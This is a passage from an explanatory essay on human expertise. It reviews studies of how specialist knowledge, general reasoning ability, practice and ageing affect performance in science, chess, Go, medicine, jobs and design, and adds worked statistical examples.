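Schunn and Anderson wanted to know which skills scientists keep outside their field. They compared four psychologists who studied memory with six who worked in social or developmental psychology. The groups had similar careers, averaging 41 and 36 journal articles, but the memory researchers had published about 20 works on memory on average and the others about 1.5. The study also included thirty undergraduates, whom they divided by their scores on the math section of a university admission test.

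The problem was to test two explanations of the spacing effect, which is people's tendency to remember material better if they spread out their study sessions. One is that spread-out sessions link the material to more varied surroundings, some of which are likely to resemble those of the later test. The other is that the mind uses the gaps between sessions to estimate how long it will need the material. Participants designed experiments on a computer by setting six variables, such as the length of the gaps and the type of memory test. The program then produced results from a mathematical model that was inconsistent with the first explanation and mostly consistent with the second.

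| Measure | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Undergraduates, higher maths scores | Undergraduates, lower maths scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Judged at least one theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Drew correct conclusions about single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| Ran an experiment that was far too easy or too hard | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

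The skills in the first two rows carried over completely. Both groups of psychologists designed experiments to test the theories and used the results to judge them, while many undergraduates did neither. The psychologists also never broke basic rules for choosing values, such as making the conditions different enough to have a visible effect, but undergraduates broke them about a third of the time. The differences in the last two rows were too small to be statistically reliable, and the 17 per cent of other psychologists was one person.

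Other skills depended on specialty. The memory researchers knew that results often depend on the type of memory test, so they were more likely to vary it. They also always set the delay before the test in the same range as the gaps between study sessions, where the second theory made important predictions, while the other psychologists often did not. All four memory researchers discovered that the first theory was wrong, while far fewer of the other participants did. The memory researchers also needed fewer experiments, an average of 2.8 compared with 4.8 for the other psychologists, because they could handle more complicated ones.

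Across ten general skills, psychologists from other areas did as well as the specialists, and both groups did far better than the undergraduates. Across three specialist skills, the psychologists from other areas did no better than the undergraduates. Working outside a specialty can therefore remove an expert's advantage in one part of a task without reducing it in another.

The general skills don't seem to depend only on reasoning ability. Across all ten skills, undergraduates with higher mathematics scores (averaging 728) did only very slightly better than those with lower scores (averaging 586). They did much better at keeping the theories in mind and showed signs of an advantage on a few other skills. All the undergraduates had scored above the national median, so ability might matter more in a wider group. But the psychologists had probably learned most of these skills through years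 of research. The skills are therefore knowledge too, although they belong to no single specialty, and someone who lost only the facts about memory would keep them.

Schunn and Anderson made the task unusually accessible to outsiders. They chose a problem without jargon, explained the two theories and provided a list of variables. In real research, a newcomer would have to think of the theories and variables or find them in the literature, so the instructions supplied some of the knowledge the outsiders lacked. The outsiders were also social and developmental psychologists, whose fields are close to memory research and share some of its methods.

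Schunn and Anderson suggest that their results differ from those in chess because recognition helps a great deal in chess but should matter less in scientific discovery, which by definition involves new problems. This is plausible, but scientists working outside their field still produced worse designs than specialists in Schraagen's study, and most of those in Schunn and Anderson's study failed to identify the false theory. Their general skills made them much better than novices at doing research, but not as good as specialists at finding the right answer.

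### Chemists and Soviet agriculture

The general skills may also fail to carry over to a more distant field. In a 1983 experiment by Voss, Tyler and Yengo, which Schunn and Anderson describe, participants imagined running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of poor harvests and explained how they would increase crop production. Some were political scientists, who specialized either in the Soviet Union or in another subject, such as Latin America. The others were academic chemists and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

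Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was and then proposed a few abstract solutions, while the chemists and undergraduates spent little time on this and proposed many concrete ones. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument. The political scientists from other specialties kept their general approach to policy problems, but their arguments were as short as those of the chemists and undergraduates.

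Long arguments usually indicate reasoning rather than memory, so this result supports the view that reasoning depends on knowledge. To argue that a reform would raise production, a person has to know how farms would respond, what officials would do about it and what would happen next. Someone who doesn't know one of these steps can't reason to the next. A long argument isn't necessarily correct, though, and nobody could test the proposals on Soviet farms.

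The chemists were trained scientists, but they did no better than the undergraduates. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the necessary skills but lacked the knowledge to apply them. Unlike physicists who have tried to design a weapon without specialist knowledge, the chemists couldn't start from laws they already knew.

An old theory by the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth accounts for much of this. They proposed that a skill transfers from one field to another only as far as the two fields require the same components. Gobet and colleagues give the example of a pianist, who can use their knowledge of music theory to understand a violin concerto but can't play it without much more training. Chess players' ability to plan doesn't carry over even to the Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to test planning. Chess players do still play well in an unfamiliar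 opening, because most of the components are the same. A chemist given the problem of running Soviet agriculture has very few of the components that a specialist in the field would use.

### Doctors from one case to the next

Doctors can lose much of their advantage even within their own profession. In *Medical Problem Solving*, Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka (1978) found that a doctor's success on one case poorly predicted the same doctor's success on another, a pattern researchers call content specificity. If doctors relied mainly on a general diagnostic skill, those with more of it should have done better on nearly every case. The finding makes more sense if each case draws on different knowledge.

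Some doctors may still be consistently better than others, because a single case is a very short test. Suppose the correlation between scores on any two cases is r. The expected correlation between a doctor's average on k cases and their average on another k similar cases is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If doctors' scores on any two single cases correlate at only 0.2, their scores on two sets of ten cases correlate at 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. Differences between doctors can therefore be large and stable even when scores on single cases are only weakly related.

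Those differences could come from general reasoning or from how much each doctor knows. For example, one doctor might know 80 per cent of the conditions that patients bring and another 60 per cent, with neither able to diagnose a condition they don't know. The first doctor will do better over a year, but if what each knows is independent of what the other knows, only the second will get the diagnosis right in 12 per cent of cases (0.6 × 0.2). Differences in knowledge alone can produce this pattern, since neither doctor in the example does any reasoning.

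Gobet and colleagues conclude from studies of medicine, political science and experimental design that experts fall back on general rules of thumb when they can't use their specialist knowledge, and that they perform somewhat less expertly as a result. A doctor who meets an unfamiliar condition can use such rules to rule out an emergency, order a basic test or refer the patient to a specialist. Referral is often the best choice, and it works because the specialist has the knowledge the doctor lacks.

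## Correlations between ability, knowledge and performance

Even people with the same training differ in how well they diagnose patients, fly aircraft or play the piano. Researchers can test a large group for general ability and knowledge of their field, and calculate how closely each is related to performance. They usually report a correlation, r, which is 0 if two measures have no straight-line relationship and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Its square, r², is the share of the variance in one measure, or the differences between people, that the other accounts for. A reasoning test that correlates with performance at 0.3 therefore accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in performance.

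Correlational studies can include thousands of people doing real jobs, which experiments on expertise can't. But nobody in them loses knowledge, so they provide only indirect evidence of how removing it would affect performance.

### Does general ability stop mattering?

Psychologists generally agree that ability helps people learn a complicated skill. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, report that ability tests correlate at about 0.5 with performance in job training. Psychologists disagree about whether ability also helps people who are already skilled.

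Anders Ericsson, co-author of the theory of long-term working memory, thought that experts owe their performance to deliberate practice, meaning effortful activities designed specifically to improve it. In *Rethinking Expertise*, Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2015) describe the deliberate practice theory's boldest claim, that enough such practice is both necessary and sufficient for expertise in healthy people. According to the theory, differences in general ability may affect novices, but experts "circumvent" them with acquired mechanisms. In 2007, Ericsson and two colleagues wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that experts' performance, whether in chess or medicine, is unrelated to their IQ.

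The idea fits chunking theory well, because a master who recognizes familiar patterns needs less short-term memory and less calculation than a beginner. If Ericsson was right, ability should correlate with performance among beginners, and the correlation should weaken as people improve.

General ability could still be useful to an expert who had lost their knowledge. On Ericsson's account, experts use knowledge to do what they once did with general ability. Without that knowledge, they would be in something like the beginner's position, where general ability affects performance.

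Hambrick and colleagues accept that knowledge and practice usually account for more of the differences between people than ability does, but they doubt that the effect of ability disappears. Ackerman (2013) considers extreme positions on nature or nurture long discredited and calls Ericsson's position the most extreme current one on the nurture side.

### Chess players' intelligence and practice

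Individual studies of chess players have found different correlations between IQ and rating. Two studies with about 25 players each found almost no correlation. A third, with 90 players, found a correlation of 0.35, but even with this larger sample, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.52.

*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. The team later corrected a mistake in how they had allowed for studies that reported several scores for the same players (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2018). The correction lowered the average correlation between cognitive ability and chess skill from 0.24 to 0.22. The results for fluid ability and short-term memory remained statistically significant, but those for crystallized ability and processing speed did not.

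In the corrected figures that Hambrick and colleagues report, fluid ability correlated with chess skill much more strongly among weaker, unranked players (0.33) than among stronger, ranked ones (0.10). It accounted for 11 per cent of the variance in skill in the first group and 1 per cent in the second.

Ericsson's theory predicts a drop like this, but skill may not be the cause. Nearly all the unranked players were children and nearly all the ranked ones were adults. Skill was also measured differently in the two groups, with Elo ratings for ranked players and a chess test for unranked ones. The chess test may resemble an intelligence test more than a tournament does. In the original analysis, the correlation was 0.27 among ranked young players and 0.11 among ranked adults. The difference wasn't statistically reliable, but it suggests that age could account for some of the apparent effect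 of skill.

The correlation with chess skill also depended on the type of ability. In the original figures, it was 0.35 for numerical ability, 0.19 for verbal ability and only 0.13 for visuospatial ability (thinking about shapes and positions), which is surprising for a game played on a board. Measures specific to chess usually correlate much more strongly with skill, and Hambrick and colleagues cite a study in which one correlated with rating at 0.68.

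Knowledge of chess seems to matter from very early on. Petrova (2026), in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, reports on a study by Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues, *Cognitive foundations of chess performance in novice players*. The team tested 51 university students with six months to two years of basic training. The students solved ten chess puzzles, which the team used to estimate their ratings, and took four general tests: remembering a sequence of squares in reverse, sorting cards by a rule that changes, moving discs between pegs, and mentally rotating shapes. They also had five seconds to memorize each of 40 boards, half from real games and half random.

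The students placed more pieces correctly on the real boards than on the random ones, as masters do. Their recall of real boards was the best predictor of their estimated ratings and accounted for 35 per cent of the variance. Memory for squares was also related to rating, but its contribution was not statistically significant in the analysis of all the measures together. Planning and flexibility didn't predict rating.

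Petrova concludes that beginners rely on familiar patterns more than on calculating ahead. This favours stored knowledge, since general ability should matter most among beginners. But the sample was small, and ten chess puzzles are a rough measure of playing strength. The team also used general puzzles to measure calculation, and a student who is poor at moving discs between pegs may still be good at working out a sequence of chess moves.

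In *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development throughout the life span*, Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2019) tracked chess players over their careers to study how intelligence and practice work together. Both improved the players' ratings, and the more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice, improving faster and reaching a higher peak.

Meireles, Mendes-Neves and Mendes-Moreira report in *Practice Structure Predicts Skill Growth in Online Chess* that, in work by Vaci and colleagues, practice and intelligence each accounted for 17 per cent of the variance in ratings when considered alone, but together accounted for 47 per cent, more than the 34 per cent expected from adding the two. This can happen when an hour of practice helps some players more than others, or when less able players practise more, so that each factor partly masks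 the other's effect. Either way, nobody can divide a player's rating into a part due to practice and a part due to intelligence. Meireles and colleagues also criticize the use of raw ratings, because gaining 100 points is harder for a player rated 2100 than for one rated 1200.

If relearning works like first learning, an intelligent player who lost their knowledge of chess would rebuild it sooner than a less intelligent one, but would still have to practise. Roland Grabner, a co-author, thinks numerical ability helps players calculate moves, but according to a University of Graz article, it is no substitute for practice.

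### Range restriction

A correlation depends on how much the people in a sample differ. In an article by PsyPost (2016), Burgoyne compares top chess players with the world's best basketball players. Among them, height has almost no correlation with points scored, but only because nearly all of them are tall. Statisticians call this range restriction. If researchers or employers have selected people on one of the two measures, the correlation in the selected group is

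r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation among everyone, and u is the standard deviation of the selected group divided by that of everyone. If selection halves the standard deviation, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.28.

Burgoyne and colleagues found a narrow range of ratings in their ranked samples, with an average standard deviation of 148 Elo points compared with the 200 they took as normal for the rating system. Applying the formula in reverse with u = 148/200 raises the correlation for ranked players from 0.10 to only 0.13, still far below the 0.33 for unranked players. But the result depends heavily on the comparison group. If the standard deviation among all chess players, including people who play only at home, were 400 points, the correlation would rise to 0.26, and most of the difference would disappear.

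The chess data give less support to the idea that top players are about equally intelligent. In the five studies that reported IQ, the average was 120.5, but the standard deviation was 14.8, almost the same as in the general population. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players' general ability is about half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, above that of non-players. Better-designed studies of training in chess, music or memory found little or no benefit to general ability, so the more likely explanation is that able people take up chess or stay with it.

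Differences in ability can predict achievement even within the top 1 per cent. One American project gave a university admission test to gifted children by the age of 13 and followed those who scored in the top 1 per cent into adulthood. Hambrick and colleagues report that people at the 99.9th percentile were about five times as likely as those at the 99.1st to publish in a scientific or technical journal, and about three times as likely to receive a patent. The test included learned mathematics and vocabulary, so it wasn't a pure measure of fluid ability. But the result is evidence against the idea that ability makes no difference above a certain level.

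### Reasoning about Go

Most studies compare a general reasoning test with some overall measure of skill, so they can't show whether experts have a separate ability to reason within their own field. *Expertise and age-related changes in components of intelligence* (Masunaga and Horn, 2001) tested for one in 263 male Go players at 48 levels of skill. The players took standard tests of fluid reasoning, memory and speed, and tests of the same abilities that used Go positions. In the Go reasoning test, they had to choose a move.

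Masunaga and Horn found that reasoning about Go formed a factor separate from fluid ability. If experts simply applied their general reasoning to Go, people who did well on one kind of reasoning test should have done about equally well on the other. Working memory for Go was also separate from ordinary short-term memory. *Characterizing mature human intelligence* (2001), which reports related findings, describes this kind of expert reasoning as drawing on large stores of knowledge.

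The two kinds of reasoning still overlapped. The table shows how fluid ability correlated with players' choice of moves and official rank, according to Hambrick and colleagues.

| Players | Choice of moves | Go rank |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Intermediate players | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| Experts | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Professionals | 0.18 | −0.26 |

The correlations with move choice didn't differ reliably between the groups, so there is no evidence that fluid ability stopped mattering as players improved. However, there were only about 20 professionals, and a correlation of 0.18 in such a small group could easily be due to chance. None of the correlations with rank was statistically significant. Tests with Go content predicted performance much better, correlating on average 0.46 with move choice and 0.47 with rank.

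Fluid ability was related to choosing good moves but not to rank, which is odd because the best-ranked players generally chose the best moves. Hambrick and colleagues suggest this is because the test presented unfamiliar positions, whereas skilled players can steer real games towards familiar ones. If so, experts rely more on general reasoning when their stored patterns don't fit the position, and would need it most if they lost those patterns.

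The separate factor supports the hypothesis that experts' reasoning depends on stored knowledge, but a test of reasoning with Go positions inevitably also tests knowledge of Go. Some players who did well may have recognized the right move without working it out. The study shows that fluid ability can't substitute for whatever Go players use, but we can't tell from it how much of that is reasoning.

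### Maps, music, poker and flying

If knowledge makes general ability less important, ability should affect performance most among people who know little. Researchers can test this by checking for an interaction, meaning that the effect of ability on performance depends on how much a person knows.

In 2012, David Hambrick and colleagues studied ability and knowledge with a realistic task from geology. They had 67 people with widely varying knowledge of the subject make a bedrock map, which shows the structure of the rock in an area. Most of that rock is out of sight, so a mapmaker has to infer the structure from visible features such as outcrops. Visuospatial ability predicted the accuracy of the maps, but only among people with less geological knowledge.

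A geologist who knows what structures to expect may not need to work out the shape of the rock from scratch. Someone without that knowledge has to imagine how the visible pieces could join underground, which is easier with good spatial ability. Knowledge and general ability would then partly substitute for each other.

Elizabeth Meinz and Hambrick tested 57 pianists on sight-reading, or playing a piece they hadn't seen before. Deliberate practice accounted for 45 per cent of the variance in their performance. Working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, accounted for another 7.4 per cent. It helped pianists with a lot of practice about as much as those with little. Sight-readers have to look ahead while playing, and practice may not remove that demand on memory.

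Meinz and colleagues found something similar with 155 students who played Texas Hold 'em poker. Poker knowledge accounted for about 36 per cent of the variance in skills such as judging the strength of a hand, and working memory for another 7 per cent. Working memory was about equally useful at every level of poker knowledge.

Daniel Morrow and colleagues tested how well 86 pilots and 96 non-pilots understood and remembered instructions from air traffic control. General ability accounted for 29 per cent of the variance in their scores, and aviation expertise for a further 37 per cent. Again, the effect of ability was similar at all levels of expertise. However, listening to instructions is only part of a pilot's work, and anyone with a good memory could do it fairly well.

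By contrast, Sohn and Doane's study of 25 novice and 25 expert pilots found that working memory predicted awareness of the flight situation only in those who scored low on a test of skilled memory for aviation. The theory of long-term working memory predicts this result, because pilots with good memory for aviation should need less ordinary working memory.

Hambrick and colleagues counted 15 studies that tested whether expertise weakens the effect of ability. Three found that it does, ten found no evidence that it does, and two were mixed or unclear. This count makes the case against Ericsson look stronger than it is, because most of the studies were too small to detect even a large change.

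One of the ten compared surgeons on a simulated operation. Visuospatial ability correlated with skill at 0.39 among 48 less experienced surgeons and at 0.02 among 45 more experienced ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.067). With groups of this size, a correlation has to fall from about 0.40 to zero for the difference to be significant. The pianists and poker players were also too few to rule out a moderate decline.

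Small studies have also misled people by making ability seem irrelevant. In 1986 Ceci and Liker found that experts at predicting the odds in horse races had an average IQ of 100.8, against 99.3 for non-experts. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that IQ correlated with picking the top horse at 0.35 among the 14 experts and −0.25 among the 16 non-experts. If anything, ability mattered more to the experts, but 30 people are far too few to settle the question.

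The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, practice makes differences in ability matter less on simple tasks that people learn to do automatically, but these differences remain important on complex tasks that need continuous control. For example, someone who practices adding 2 and 2 soon remembers the answer, but a pianist can't memorize a new piece before sight-reading it.

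### Years on the job

Studies of ordinary work are much larger. The American military tested recruits' ability when they enlisted and later observed them doing tasks from their jobs. Hambrick and colleagues analysed the results for 10,088 people in 31 jobs. In this research, a test's validity means its correlation with job performance.

| Time in the job | People | Correlation between ability and performance |
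|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 747 | 0.34 |
| 13 to 24 months | 5,234 | 0.21 |
| 25 to 36 months | 2,338 | 0.19 |
| 37 months or more | 1,769 | 0.22 |

The correlation dropped after the first year and then stayed about the same. In an earlier analysis of this project, the gap between the highest and lowest ability groups narrowed from about one standard deviation in the first year to just over half of one. After more than three years, the lowest group still hadn't reached the highest group's starting level.

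Three years is short compared with the career of a surgeon or grandmaster. Data on 16,058 American civilian workers cover longer periods. The correlation between ability and performance declined somewhat with experience but was still 0.20 among people with more than ten years in the job. The study measured performance by supervisors' ratings, and supervisors may give bright employees credit for more than the quality of their work. Nobody has comparable figures for 20 years of experience, so the correlation could still disappear later.

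The evidence on different kinds of jobs is mixed. If ability stops mattering on tasks people can do automatically, its validity should fall most in simple, repetitive work. Validity did fall with experience in low-complexity jobs, but it rose slightly in jobs that required a high tolerance for repetition.

A lasting correlation doesn't show that experienced workers depend on fluid ability. The military test measured arithmetic, mathematical knowledge, reading comprehension and vocabulary, much of which people learn at school. Across more than 400 studies from the past hundred years, tests of crystallized ability predicted school and college grades, success in training and job performance better than tests of fluid ability did, though fluid tests also predicted grades. If fluid reasoning were the main reason able workers perform better, abstract puzzles should have predicted job performance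 at least as well as vocabulary tests did.

A large vocabulary may identify people who have made good use of earlier chances to learn and who go on to learn more about the job, even though vocabulary itself doesn't help anyone repair a tank. Among soldiers, scores on the military test correlated at 0.46 with job knowledge, as expected from Cattell's investment theory. Some of the apparent effect of ability on performance therefore probably comes from what able people know. They would lose part of their advantage without that knowledge, although they might regain that knowledge faster than others.

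Tests of subject knowledge also predict success in science slightly better than general tests do. Hambrick and colleagues report an analysis of the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use to select graduate students. After statistical corrections, scores on the general test correlated at 0.20 with how often other researchers later cited a student's publications, and at 0.10 with research productivity. Scores on the subject tests correlated at 0.24 with citations and 0.21 with productivity.

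Range restriction affects job studies because employers have already rejected many weak applicants. In a smaller set of the military data, correcting for it raised the typical correlation from 0.26 to 0.38. Researchers disagree about how much to correct. The standard estimate for general ability and job performance had long been 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had been correcting too much. Most of the studies had tested existing employees, who usually hadn't been hired on the basis of the test, so their scores probably varied almost as much as those of applicants. Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 and estimated 0.40 for tests of job knowledge. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that restriction can be substantial among existing employees too, and that researchers who don't correct for it underestimate how well the test predicts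 performance.

By these estimates, ability accounts for either a quarter or a tenth of the variance in job performance. The difference matters to employers, but neither figure is the share of an individual worker's performance that comes from ability.

### Variance explained and what removal would do

Suppose five engineers take a test of bridge design. Knowledge of structures adds 60 points to each score, and reasoning adds 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 points, depending on the engineer. Their scores are 65, 70, 75, 80 and 85. Reasoning explains all of the variance and knowledge explains none, because all five engineers have the same knowledge. Without it, their average score would fall from 75 to 15.

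Now add five people who reason just as well as the engineers but know nothing about structures. They score 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Reasoning produces a variance of 50 within each group. The two group averages, 75 and 15, are each 30 points from the overall average, so knowledge produces a variance of 30², or 900. Its share is now

900 / (900 + 50) = 95%

The engineers work as they did before, but the share of variance in performance that knowledge explains has risen from zero to 95 per cent because different people took the test. Testing only the five engineers is the extreme case of range restriction, because their knowledge does not vary and so cannot correlate with performance.

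Researchers also can't tell from the engineers' scores whether reasoning would work without the knowledge. Perhaps reasoning adds its 5 to 25 points only for someone who understands structures. The five scores and their correlations would be the same, but engineers who lost their knowledge would score zero instead of an average of 15. To tell the difference, researchers need results from people who lack the knowledge.

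Figures for practice can be misread in the same way. Ullén and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which deliberate practice explained 26 per cent of the variance in performance at games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sports, 4 per cent in education and 1 per cent in the professions. Training can be essential to a profession even when practice explains so little of the variance within it. All working surgeons, for example, have had years of training, and untrained people do not operate, so differences in performance among surgeons don't show how much that training matters.

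Poor measurement may also have lowered the reported correlations between practice and performance. Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) object that many of the studies counted hours without checking whether the practice suited the individual learner. In their study of 178 chess players, the relationship between practice and skill depended substantially on how individualized the practice was. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, a study of 44,213 players on Chess.com, found that they spent more than 90 per cent of their time playing games, although activities closer to deliberate practice improved their ratings much more efficiently. A study that counts only total hours therefore treats more and less useful activities alike.

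A factor that explains little variance can still be useful for choosing between people. Hambrick and colleagues give the example of an employer who hires one in ten applicants for a job at which 20 per cent of applicants would succeed. Using a test with a validity of 0.30, which explains 9 per cent of the variance, raises the success rate among those hired to 37 per cent. The test can help the employer choose whom to hire, but its validity doesn't measure how well the new employees would perform if they forgot what they learned in training.

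The choice of participants also affects the figures for pilots. More than half of the people in Morrow and colleagues' study weren't pilots, which would tend to increase the share of variance that expertise explained. That share was 37 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in a similar study of 91 people, all of them pilots. General ability also explained less in the second study, 22 per cent instead of 29, so differences between the studies' tasks may be part of the reason.

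Studies that include people with little knowledge, such as the one on bedrock mapping, are more useful than the percentages for predicting the effect of removing an expert's knowledge, because they show how much general ability helps someone without it. But the novices in these studies never had the knowledge. The psychologists kept their habits of scientific work when they designed experiments outside their specialty. A geologist who forgot geology might also keep such habits, which the novices lacked, and so do better than a novice with the same spatial ability.

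## Experts who age or suffer brain damage

Age and illness can weaken one part of an expert's ability and spare another. Most people lose fluid ability decades before they lose much of their knowledge, so ageing experts have to rely more and more on what they know. Damage to the front of the brain can have a similar effect much more suddenly. Some diseases of the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, destroy knowledge in people who can still solve abstract puzzles.

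### When each ability peaks

Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, analysed the scores of 1,660 American adults aged 20 to 90 on the latest edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test. Fluid reasoning was highest in the youngest group, aged 20 to 24. Verbal comprehension, which is close to crystallized ability, peaked at 45 to 54, stayed fairly stable until the early seventies and fell sharply at around 80. Speed declined fastest, and by their mid-sixties people were more than a standard deviation slower than the youngest group.

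Older Americans have had less schooling on average, which would lower their scores even if ageing had no effect. Winter and colleagues therefore weighted each person by

weight = share of 25- to 34-year-olds with that level of education / share of the person's own age group with it

If 40 per cent of the younger adults have a degree but only 20 per cent of the oldest group do, each graduate in the oldest group counts as two people. The weights correct for the amount of schooling but not for other differences between generations, such as what schools taught. However, much earlier generations showed a similar pattern. *Cognition in Healthy Aging* describes a study of 1,191 people between 10 and 60 who took tests from the First World War. Age made little difference to their scores for general information and much more to their scores for number series and verbal analogies.

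### Chess players over a lifetime

Professional chess players keep improving after their early twenties, when they should be at their best if expert performance depended only on fluid ability. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, compared the moves in more than 24,000 professional tournament games from a 125-year period with the best moves according to a chess engine. Many players appeared at several ages, so the team could compare them with their younger selves. Players improved sharply until their early twenties and then more slowly until they peaked at about 35. Cosmos' *Technology helps make better chess players* describes the decline after 45 as slight.

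Chess performance combines abilities that peak at different ages. Players perform best at the age when the gains from another year of learning no longer exceed the losses from ageing. The World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves* (2020) presents 35 as the age when humans reach their "cognitive peak", but the study measured chess performance.

Suppose that after t years of serious play, knowledge has added 120 × ln(t) points to a player's rating, and that ageing costs 6 points a year. The rating then changes each year by about

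120/t − 6

This is zero when t is 20, so someone who started at 15 peaks at 35. By 60, the player has gained another 97 points from knowledge and lost 150 to ageing. They are 53 points weaker than at 35 and can expect to score 42 per cent against their younger self. Without that added knowledge, the gap would be 150 points and the expected score would be 30 per cent. This example uses invented numbers and treats the effects of knowledge and reasoning as additive, but it shows how knowledge could hide a large loss of reasoning.

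Strittmatter and colleagues also found that later generations peaked at younger ages, and suggest that digital training lets players gain experience sooner. Human brains can't have changed much in 125 years, so learning must help determine when players peak.

The average decline may look smaller than it is because players who get much worse often stop competing. Suppose ten players are all rated 2400 at age 40. By 60, five have dropped to 2350 and still play, while the other five dropped to 2100 and retired. The average among those still playing has fallen by 50 points, but the average for all ten has fallen by 175. Following the same players over time only partly solves this problem, because retired players produce no more games to analyse.

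In 1981, Charness studied how 34 chess players, whose ages and ratings were unrelated, chose their moves. Older players chose moves as good as those of younger players with the same rating and seemed to need less search to find them, but they were worse at remembering the positions afterwards.

Players with equal ratings should choose about equally good moves, so that result alone is little evidence about ageing. The difference in memory does show that an older player can reach the same standard with weaker recall. The older players may have made up for it by knowing better which moves to look at and how to judge them. However, some of them had probably been stronger when younger, and a 60-year-old whose rating has fallen from 2100 to 1900 has not fully made up for the effects of ageing.

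### Money and ordinary work

Most people make financial decisions for decades, and researchers can measure what their mistakes cost. In 2009, the economist Sumit Agarwal and colleagues reported that American borrowers made the fewest costly mistakes, such as paying avoidable fees, at about age 53. Fluid reasoning has been declining for about thirty years by that age.

Ye Li and colleagues (2015) combined people's credit reports with separate tests of fluid ability, general knowledge and financial knowledge. They found that financial knowledge and experience could offset the decline in fluid ability. Part of older people's advantage in credit scores may have nothing to do with knowledge, because lenders' scoring formulas reward a long record of repaying debts. Experience should help more with familiar decisions, such as choosing a mortgage, than with a kind of investment that didn't exist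 when the person was learning about money.

*Job Crafting* reports that research on workers has found no clear decline in job performance with age, and suggests that gains in knowledge may be one reason. But older workers may also be more conscientious, put in more effort or reshape their jobs to suit themselves. For example, a senior engineer who passes unfamiliar problems to younger colleagues might show no drop in performance even if their reasoning has declined.

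Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2025) combined average age trends for mental abilities with those for personality traits such as conscientiousness and emotional stability, and found that the total was highest between 55 and 60. The age of this peak depends on how they weighted each trait. An index of fluid ability alone would peak in the early twenties. Their index combines traits that might help at work, but it doesn't measure how well people do their jobs.

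### People who lose more reasoning also gain less knowledge

These findings suggest that knowledge makes up for declining reasoning, but averages can hide differences between individuals. *A strong dependency between changes in fluid and crystallized abilities* (Tucker-Drob, de la Fuente and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the people who lost the most fluid ability also gained the most knowledge.

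The Max Planck Society's *People with less memory loss in old age gain more knowledge* describes an analysis of two studies, one of 5,566 Americans and the other of 3,320 Swedes, that tested people repeatedly for up to 18 years. In both, changes in fluid and crystallized ability were very highly correlated. People who lost more fluid ability gained less crystallized ability, or even lost some.

The textbook picture can still be right about the average. Suppose one woman loses 2 points of fluid ability over ten years and gains 8 points of crystallized ability, while another loses 10 and gains 1. On average they lose 6 points of fluid ability and gain 4.5 of crystallized ability, which fits the textbook picture. But the woman who most needed knowledge to make up for her losses gained almost none. Ulman Lindenberger, one of the researchers, concludes that this pattern sets tighter limits on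 how far knowledge can compensate. An earlier analysis, summarized in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *A meta-analysis of studies of cognitive aging* (2019), found that memory, reasoning and speed also tend to decline together.

An impressive 70-year-old surgeon may therefore have kept more reasoning ability than most people of that age, rather than compensated for losing it. However, the researchers measured crystallized ability with tests such as vocabulary, and the knowledge a surgeon uses every day may last longer. Even so, ageing is a poor substitute for an experiment that removes only reasoning.

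### An architect who could not develop a design

Brain injuries can separate crystallized knowledge from fluid reasoning more sharply than aging does. Researchers asked an architect with damage to his right prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, to design a new layout for their laboratory. They gave the same task to a healthy architect of similar age and education.

The injured architect understood the task and remarked that "this is a very simple problem". He still had a sophisticated knowledge of architecture and used it skilfully to work out what the problem involved, but he had great trouble moving on to solving it. He didn't begin a preliminary design, the stage at which architects try out rough ideas, until two thirds of the session had passed. He produced three separate fragments but didn't develop them or use one to improve another. Abstract ideas from earlier in the session didn't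 carry over into his designs, and he never got as far as working out the details.

The researchers thought he had lost the ability to make what they call lateral transformations, which turn one idea into a different one rather than a more detailed version of itself. For example, an architect might sketch a row of desks along a wall, notice that they block the light and try grouping them in the middle. A rough sketch helps because it leaves most decisions open. The researchers thought the injury had damaged the system that works with such vague and changeable ideas.

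If expertise were mostly stored knowledge, an architect who kept that knowledge should still have been able to produce an ordinary design for a simple room. This case is strong evidence that knowledge is not enough for open-ended work, but weaker evidence about more routine work, because a problem with a standard solution might not have required him to develop anything. It also doesn't show that he had lost fluid ability. He may still have been able to solve abstract puzzles, which have clear rules and one right answer, even though he couldn't design a room.

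The comparison also involved only one other architect. Healthy architects differ in how they work, and some may spend a long time on the problem before drawing anything. Such differences are unlikely to explain why he failed to develop any of his three fragments, but they could partly explain his late start.

### High IQs and low fluid scores

Doctors had long known that some patients with damaged frontal lobes had normal or even high IQ scores but serious trouble in daily life. In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) thought this might be because the standard IQ test included vocabulary and general information, which patients could answer from memory. In their study, patients with superior IQs scored 20 to 60 points lower on a conventional test of fluid ability.

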